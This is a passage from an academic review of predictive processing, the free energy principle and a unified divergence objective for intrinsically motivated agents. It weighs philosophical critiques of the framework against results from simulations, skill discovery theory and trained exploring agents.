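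On another account, an explanation must identify causes. Colombo and Hartmann (2017), in *Bayesian Cognitive Science, Unification, and Explanation*, argue that the unity of Bayesian cognitive science comes from its mathematics, not from a hypothesis that one kind of mechanism produces all the phenomena. Their main example is how people combine sources of information. Suppose sight and touch give independent estimates of an object's height, with variances of 1 and 4. The best combination weights sight by 0.8 and touch by 0.2, and its variance is 0.8, lower than that of either estimate alone. Researchers have applied the same equation to sensory, motor and social phenomena, but this does not imply that a single mechanism underlies them.

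The mathematics can still help to find causes. Colombo and Hartmann hold that a Bayesian model can guide the search for mechanisms and help decide between rival proposals, and that it has explanatory force to the extent that it does. They describe a 2002 experiment in which Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people which of two objects was taller. Ernst and Banks first measured how variable the judgements were with sight alone and with touch alone. They put those figures into an equation to predict the variability with both senses together, and the observed value was very close. When they made the visual image noisier, people relied more on touch, as the equation implies. Ernst and Banks took the quantities in the equation from one set of conditions and tested it in another, which is not possible with the shutter's target.

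Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, deny that the Bayesian approach is simpler or more unifying than its rivals. Gładziejewski (2019), in *Mechanistic unity of the predictive mind*, disputes that the free energy principle brings explanatory unity to cognitive science.

The harshest criticism comes from Litwin and Miłkowski, who argue that much of predictive processing's apparent reach comes from using one word for several things. Precision, for example, is a technical term for how little a signal varies, but researchers have equated it with confidence, trust, salience and attention without explaining how it gives rise to each. It is similarly easy to confuse the potential and realised senses of "empowerment".

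Their other complaint concerns the consistency fallacy, which is treating data as support for a theory merely because the theory can accommodate them. In the rubber hand illusion, people see a dummy hand being stroked in time with their own hidden hand and begin to feel that the dummy is theirs. Jakub Limanowski and Felix Blankenburg compared nine models of how brain areas influence one another during the illusion. In the winning model, signals strengthened from sensory areas up to an area that combines the senses, which they interpreted as support for predictive coding. Litwin and Miłkowski reply that the signals might strengthen simply because sight and touch agree. They also show that one could give a predictive account of models in which the signals strengthened downward or in both directions, so no result would have counted against the theory.

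The practical success of existing methods only weakly supports the joint divergence, because the framework has a target for whichever method works better. It covers both maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which has no term for information between actions and inputs, and skill discovery, which is built around such information.

### What defenders say

Litwin and Miłkowski consider several replies from defenders of predictive processing. One is that any young research programme is untidy, and that careless applications are not the theory's fault. Litwin and Miłkowski accept the point about youth but note that defenders cite the growing number of applications as evidence of unifying power, which they shouldn't do if many are careless. Another reply is that the free energy principle supplies the missing foundation. Litwin and Miłkowski answer that a principle covering everything from single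 cells to people must be too permissive to determine how a brain works.

Other defenders regard predictive processing as a toolbox, not a grand theory. Litwin and Miłkowski have some sympathy with that view, provided that what people build with the tools is coherent. In *Testable or bust*, Miłkowski and Litwin (2022) argue that predictive processing is a computational framework and not a unifying theory, because flexible adjustments let it model even impossible phenomena. In their summary of the paper, they say that frameworks should still be productive, should not need constant ad hoc repair, and can be judged on whether their computations are tractable.

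That summary attributes part of the problem to the complete class theorem, a result in statistics. Under certain conditions, any decision rule that no other rule beats in every case is optimal for some prior beliefs. Hafner and colleagues cite work on this theorem when they interpret models as preferences. The theorem allows that interpretation, but it also means that behaviour alone may not distinguish beliefs from preferences. Someone who always carries an umbrella may think rain is likely or may hate getting wet. A target that multiplies a model by a reward factor can fit either explanation.

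The reply most relevant to the joint divergence is that a unified theory can be an advance even if it predicts nothing new. Copernicus's system was more orderly than Ptolemy's, though it did not calculate the positions of the planets any better. Litwin and Miłkowski agree that order counts, but they require the new theory to do more than translate the old descriptions into new synonyms. It must allow inferences that those descriptions did not, for instance about how phenomena are connected. They mention a taxonomy as one way to deepen understanding.

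The joint divergence meets this condition. One could not infer from the formula for empowerment alone that an exact reverse predictor makes the reward for influence cancel against the control term. Nor could one infer from a representation-learning method alone that it has a counterpart in the search for future inputs. Both inferences come from writing the objectives in one notation. The first is unwelcome to the framework's advocates, which suggests that the notation can do more than confirm existing beliefs. The framework therefore works well as a taxonomy, but whether it explains a particular agent depends on whether one can identify that agent's target.

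### Claims that could turn out false

Suppose an agent at the lever settles on action 1 four times in ten. Several accounts fit. It might have a habit, in the form of an action prior of 0.4 in a target that copies the dynamics. It might want outcome 1 one time in five and care about nothing else. It might have even preferences and a fixed reverse predictor with match odds of 9. Or someone might have built it to maximise realised empowerment. Now improve the lever so that action 1 gives outcome 1 nine times in ten, and keep everything about the agent the same:

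| Account of the agent | θ at the old lever | θ at the improved lever |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Preferred outcomes | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fixed reverse predictor | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Maximum realised empowerment | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The first three agents all minimise a divergence, so the predictions come from their particular targets, not from the minimisation itself. If the agent moves to 0.22, a supporter of the reverse predictor could still save that account by raising the match odds from 9 to about 7 million. The changed account would then restate the new behaviour and no longer fit the old behaviour.

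An artificial agent's target is in its code, so nobody needs to infer it from behaviour. If a designer changes the match odds from 9 to 99, θ falls from 0.40 to 0.17 at the original lever. The target is then a cause of the behaviour, which is the kind of explanation a mechanistic philosopher asks for. This holds only for agents trained on the whole divergence. An agent trained on the skill discovery term alone has no such target inside it, and the target in the derivation is a description added afterwards. For animals, researchers have to estimate the target in some situations and test it in others, as Ernst and Banks did with variances.

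The framework's claim that every settled agent minimises some joint divergence rules out nothing. Information gain and realised empowerment appear as terms because of algebra, and they do so for any agent for which they have finite values, including one that avoids influence and never learns. The claim that an agent finds a niche where its inputs follow its target is close to a definition of success. It becomes a prediction only when one specifies the target and the environment beforehand.

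Other claims take a risk. An agent that matches its target should keep visiting less probable inputs in the right proportions, even after it has nothing left to learn, if its environment lets it. Given a known target, an agent that settled on the most probable input would refute the claim that it matches. The recommendation to pair every representation with exploration also excludes something, since it says that an agent trained without the exploration term has an inconsistent objective. (That such an agent will perform worse is a separate claim, which needs experiments.)

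Using one target for both beliefs and preferences can make an agent more confident in a rewarding hypothesis without any evidence, a consequence that Hafner and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the lever works or has jammed. It plans to take action 1, outcome 1 has a reward of ln 3, and outcome 0 has none. The target is its model multiplied by the reward factor. If the agent forecasts future inputs from its belief and adjusts that belief to minimise the whole divergence, it weights each hypothesis by its prior probability times the exponential of the expected reward under that hypothesis. The expected reward is 0.549 nats if the lever works and zero if it has jammed, so the weights are 1.73 to 1, and the agent becomes 63 per cent confident that the lever works.

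This is wishful thinking, and the objective requires it under those assumptions. If an agent trained end to end kept its beliefs at even odds, it would not be minimising the joint divergence. A designer can prevent the wishful thinking by training beliefs only on past inputs, but then gives up the end-to-end training that Hafner and colleagues recommend.

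## What simulations and trained agents show

An objective's effect on behaviour is easiest to see when agents share a world and a way of forming beliefs and differ only in what they pursue. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares expected free energy, empowerment and the maximum occupancy principle in this way. Under the maximum occupancy principle, a theory Moreno-Bote helped to develop, an agent tries to keep its future paths of actions and states as varied as possible.

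### Three motives in one small world

The world is a grid of five squares by five, with food sources in two opposite corners. At each step the agent moves in one of four directions or stays put, and loses one unit of energy. It can store 30 units, gains 15 by landing on a source that holds food, and dies at zero. A full source has a 20 per cent chance of emptying at each step, and an empty one has the same chance of refilling. The agent can see whether a source holds food only by standing on it. Anywhere else, the signal about that source is a coin toss. (In a second version, the chance of emptying can change while the agent is on the source, but the parameters as printed leave it at 20 per cent.)

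All three agents update their beliefs about the food by Bayes' rule. The occupancy agent has no preferences about its position or energy, and in these simulations it maximises only the entropy of its future actions. It still avoids death, because a dead agent has only one available action. The expected free energy agent regards all combinations of position and energy as equally desirable, except those with zero energy. The empowerment agent seeks states from which five-step action sequences have the largest channel capacity.

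Over 100 episodes from the same starting point, the occupancy agent travelled back and forth between the two sources. The expected free energy agent went to one source and stayed there. The empowerment agent also went to a source and explored only the area around it.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that a food source minimises risk and ambiguity at once, and their parameters show by how much. On a source, only the signal about the other source is noise, so ambiguity is 1 bit per step instead of 2. Risk is lower as well. When preferences are even, risk falls as the next state becomes harder to predict, and energy is unpredictable only on a source, where the uncertainty about the next meal is 0.72 bits. A step on a source therefore scores 1.72 bits better than a step elsewhere. Walking to the other source takes eight moves, seven of them away from food, which costs about 12 bits. On arrival,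 the agent gains only 0.28 bits more than it would have gained by staying. (These figures ignore discounting and the danger of starving.)

Because the food keeps changing, the agent always has more to learn in its own corner. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect it to explore more widely in a world where uncertainty is spread over many hidden variables.

The occupancy agent has no such reason to stay, because it can act as freely on one square as on another. It wanders while it has plenty of energy and heads for food when its energy falls to about 15 units.

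The empowerment agent's behaviour is harder to interpret because it looks only five steps ahead, and the other source is eight moves away. Extending the calculation to ten steps would raise the number of action sequences for every state from 3,125 to 9.8 million. The other two agents effectively plan about 100 steps ahead, so some of the difference in behaviour may come from the horizon and not from the motive. But the motive also gives a reason to expect local behaviour. Belikov points out that an agent rewarded for having many possible next states can find them all within a small area.

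The expected free energy agent also has a setting for how strictly it follows its scores. It weights each action by exp(−dG), where a larger d makes it more likely to take the best one. Raising d from 0.5 to 10 increased its average life from 539 steps to 4,883, but it then spent 99.8 per cent of its time on a single source. At d = 0.8 its lifespan and the randomness of its actions were close to those of the occupancy agent, yet the two still used the grid differently:

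| Measure | Maximum occupancy | Expected free energy, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

The penalty for death also mattered. The stated preference against zero energy implies a penalty of 1,382, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100. With the higher penalty, the agent lived much longer and moved much less. With no penalty and d below about 2.5, it scored near-starvation as better than being full. The penalty made little difference to the nearly deterministic agent in the main comparison.

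These results support the pluralist view of Biehl and colleagues, that a designer can keep an agent's inference and change its motive. They do not test the joint divergence, because no agent in the grid minimised it. The formula implies that the behaviour of an agent that did would depend on which inputs the target covers. If an even target covers only position and energy, a source is 0.72 bits per step better than any other square. If the target also covers the signals about food, the two coin tosses provide 2 bits of variety when the agent is away from the sources, compared with 1.72 bits on a source. The agent would then do better away from food, apart from its need to eat. The grid is small enough to check this prediction by exact calculation.

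### Whether the cue causes the rise in empowerment

Wilson and colleagues use a maze to argue that exploration also increases empowerment. Visiting the cue in this maze raises the agent's empowerment from 1 bit to 1.585 bits. Before the visit, the left and right arms offer the same odds of cheese or a shock, so the three available actions have only two distinguishable results. Afterward, the agent knows which arm holds the cheese, and all three results differ. The researchers set the agent's beliefs by hand and calculated the channel capacity from them, so the increase does not describe an agent that learned.

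Wilson and colleagues do not report a control in which the cue points left or right at random, but its result can be calculated. The two arms would still look alike after the visit, so empowerment would stay at 1 bit. In this model, then, the rise in empowerment comes from the information, not from the visit itself.

The choice of sensor is a more serious problem. In the standard version of the maze in the software package pymdp, the agent also senses its position. Each action then leads to different observations from the start, so empowerment is already at its maximum and the cue cannot raise it. Wilson and colleagues designed the smaller maze for this reason. They suggest measuring empowerment only over the inputs that the agent has preferences about, such as cheese and shocks. The cue would then raise empowerment again, but the measure would depend on what the agent wants, whereas the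 original was meant to apply regardless of a creature's goals.

The result also concerns only potential empowerment. An agent that likes cheese always visits the cue and then the cheese, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that its actual empowerment is zero throughout. The maze therefore does not support the claim that minimising a divergence increases actual empowerment.

### What a set of diverse skills is good for

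In 2019, Lisa Lee, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues proposed state marginal matching, in which an agent learns to visit states in the proportions set by a target distribution. This is close to the divergence objective, with states as the inputs. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021), three of these researchers, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, used the distribution of visited states to analyse skill discovery and asked whether skills that maximise mutual information prepare an agent for a task it has not yet seen.

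The proportions of time a policy spends in each state are the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces and corners. A reward that depends on the state defines a direction, and some corner always lies farthest in that direction, so every task has a best policy at a corner. The mutual information between skills and states is the average KL divergence from each skill's state distribution to the average distribution across skills. Maximising it moves the skills to the corners, so every skill is the best policy for some task.

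The skills do not reach every corner. At the maximum, all the skills in use are equally far from their average, which limits how many there can be. There are at most as many skills as states, unless an unusual number of corners happen to be equally far away. With ten states and two actions there can be up to 1,024 corners, but skill discovery would find no more than ten. In one example with three states, it finds only two. Giving the agent more skill codes would produce duplicates. An agent that handles a new task by picking its best existing skill will therefore often do worse than the best possible policy.

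Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a more favourable result, which concerns the average of the skills:

max I(s; z) = min over ρ of max over z of KL[p(s|z) ‖ ρ(s)],

where s is a state and ρ is a starting distribution over states. On the left, the maximum is over how often the agent uses each policy z. The equation says that the average state distribution of the best skills is the starting point with the smallest distance to the farthest policy.

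The lever is an example of this if its outcome counts as the state. The best skills are always taking action 0, used 60 per cent of the time, and always taking action 1, used 40 per cent of the time. In their average outcome distribution, outcome 1 has a probability of one in five. Each skill is 0.322 bits from that average, and this distance equals the lever's capacity. If the agent used the two skills equally often, the probability of outcome 1 in the average would be one in four. Always taking action 1 would then be 0.208 bits from the average, but always taking action 0 would be 0.415 bits from it, so the largest distance would be greater than before.

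From this, Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that skill discovery best prepares an agent for the least favourable task, when the penalty is lost reward plus the divergence from the starting distribution. They describe the adaptation procedure behind this penalty as idealised. The agent adjusts its state distribution directly and exactly, whereas a real learner adjusts policy parameters and must collect data to learn their effects. The result supports mutual information as a way to prepare for unknown tasks, but the objective lacks the control and action complexity terms that accompany skill discovery in the joint divergence.

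In *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) asked why skills that an observer can tell apart should help an agent reach goals. They found that the answer depends on what counts as reaching a goal. The agent might have to be at the goal as much as possible from now on, be there at exactly step K, or get there at any time within K steps. These criteria can require different policies. For example, one may favour crossing a river by a jump that rarely succeeds, and another by a slower bridge.

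The criteria are all connected with control. Modirshanechi and colleagues define goal sensitivity as how much better an agent does when it pursues the goal it is scored on than when it pursues one chosen at random. For the first two criteria, average performance equals goal sensitivity plus 1/N, where N is the number of equally likely goals. For the third, goal sensitivity gives only a lower bound on performance.

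They then relate goal sensitivity to mutual information. Suppose that the agent must be at its goal at step K and succeeds with average probability J. The information that its final state carries about the goal is at least

log₂ N − h(J) − (1 − J) log₂(N − 1),

where h is the binary entropy. There is also an upper bound if pursuing a goal never makes the agent less likely to reach it than pursuing another one. With four goals and a success rate of 70 per cent, the information lies between 0.64 and 1.4 bits. Conversely, an agent with 1.4 bits must succeed at least 70 per cent of the time, and one with the full 2 bits must always succeed. This gives a reason to expect distinguishable skills to help, provided that the agent distinguishes them by where they end.

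The proviso matters because a set of skills could follow different routes to the same final state. The routes would identify the skills perfectly, so the mutual information between skills and whole trajectories would be maximal, but an agent could not use the skills to choose its state at step K. The skill discovery term in the joint divergence can reward such skills because its reverse predictor takes the whole sequence of inputs. Modirshanechi and colleagues conclude that no single skill objective suits every kind of goal. A designer who knows which kind matters can choose a matching objective, but the choice of intrinsic motivation then depends on knowledge of the task.

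Diversity can also go unused, because training usually gives all skills equal weight, while later goals may require only a few of them. The information measured during training is then a poor guide to performance. These results are mathematical and assume a finite set of states, any of which can serve as a goal. They explain why skill discovery could produce the benefits found in earlier experiments, but they don't show how large those benefits are.

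### Agents that plan to gain information

Researchers have applied the free energy of the expected future to trained agents as well as small worked examples. *Active Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Schneider, 2021) describes how Tschantz and colleagues used it in 2020 on several standard control problems, including Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Their agent learned a group of neural network models of its environment, used them to plan its actions, and measured its uncertainty by how much they disagreed. Computing the information gain exactly was impractical, so they approximated it by treating successive states as independent.

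Schneider built a similar agent, but it planned with expected free energy. He tested it on Mountain Car and on simulated manipulation tasks. Apart from a small penalty on its actions, an agent received no reward until it had solved the task, and each attempt lasted 50 steps. He reports that information-seeking agents solved tasks on which methods without directed exploration failed. On the manipulation tasks, he compared these agents with the best of five runs of the soft actor-critic.

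This is evidence that seeking information helps when rewards are rare. But a comparison with the soft actor-critic cannot isolate the effect of the information term, because that method also lacks a learned model and a planner. Schneider also had to adjust the balance between the terms. If the agent's preferences are too sharp, it ignores exploration, and if they are too loose, it can go on exploring after it has learned the task. He limited how much any one prediction could contribute to the information estimate, so that a single large disagreement between models would not dominate the planning.

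In a small example from his thesis, changing one part of the objective removes the agent's curiosity. A mouse can stay where it is or step to a place that has a 50% chance of containing a trap. A trap kills the mouse one time in five, and the mouse wants only to stay alive. By stepping forward, it learns whether the trap is there, but it cannot use that information.

With the usual expected free energy, whose target contains the beliefs the agent would actually form, the mouse steps forward 55 per cent of the time. Under the probabilities Schneider gives, the step provides 0.64 nats of information but scores 0.44 nats worse on preferred outcomes. When he replaces those beliefs with the ones implied by a fixed target over hidden states and observations, the mouse stays put essentially every time. The fixed target gives zero probability to being where the trap is, so going there carries a huge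 penalty however much the mouse would learn.

In this example, the gap between the two sets of beliefs determines what the mouse does, though some authors assume the gap is negligible and treat the two versions as equivalent. Schneider takes the gap's effect as evidence that curiosity comes from the approximation and not from expected free energy itself. Someone who defines expected free energy with the usual target can keep the curiosity, but then cannot claim that it follows from a fixed joint target. The example is a single calculated decision, so it shows that the versions can differ but not how often they do.

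Schneider also tested lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards), which reverses the KL divergence in mutual information. The two measures can lead an agent to choose different experiments. In one example, an agent has three equally likely hypotheses and two possible experiments, one that might almost prove the second hypothesis and one that might almost disprove it. Mutual information is higher for the first experiment (0.193 nats against 0.158), while lautum information is higher for the second (0.342 against 0.308). Over 1,000 randomly generated problems, agents using approximations of either measure identified the right hypothesis more often than agents choosing experiments at random, and the difference between the two measures was not significant.

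### Testing the sum

None of these studies trains an agent end to end on the joint divergence, with one target for its world model, actions and skills. None runs ablations on such an agent, removing one term at a time. The lever example illustrates what ablations might find. The table gives the best probability of taking action 1 when the reverse predictor is exact. In the noiseless version of the lever, action 1 always gives outcome 1.

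| Lever and target | Full divergence | Without the information term | Without the control term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lever, even target | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Original lever, 3:1 for outcome 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Noiseless lever, even target | 0.50 | Any value | 0.50 |
| Noiseless lever, 3:1 for outcome 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

Removing the information term changes nothing in the first row, but in the second row it reduces the agent's realised empowerment from 0.311 bits to zero. An ablation in one environment with one target would therefore provide little evidence about the objective in general.

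The table also shows why the success of separately built components is weak evidence for minimising the joint divergence. An agent that only maximises information about its actions behaves as in the last column, which agrees with the full divergence in just one row. When an agent combines information with reward, the designer can usually adjust the balance, whereas the joint divergence has fixed weights once the target is chosen. Separate training also avoids conflicts that appear only when one target serves several purposes, such as the wishful thinking that the joint divergence can require.

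A direct test would compare agents trained on the full divergence, on the divergence with one term removed, and on a sum whose weights the designer tunes, all with the same networks, data and planning horizon. The environment would need some variation that the agent controls and some that it does not, because without noise the full divergence and realised empowerment can agree. The researchers would need to fix the target beforehand and report how closely the agent's inputs match it, along with information gain and realised empowerment. They could not tell from reward alone whether the agent was minimising the divergence or had only benefited from one of its terms.

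The choice of environment can also keep an agent from scoring well with a fixed routine. Belikov has proposed, but not yet run, an experiment to test whether scarcity keeps intrinsically motivated agents adapting. It uses a world with limited resources, where stable habits eventually become unsustainable. An agent trained on the joint divergence would have to find new ways to match its target when its old one stopped working.
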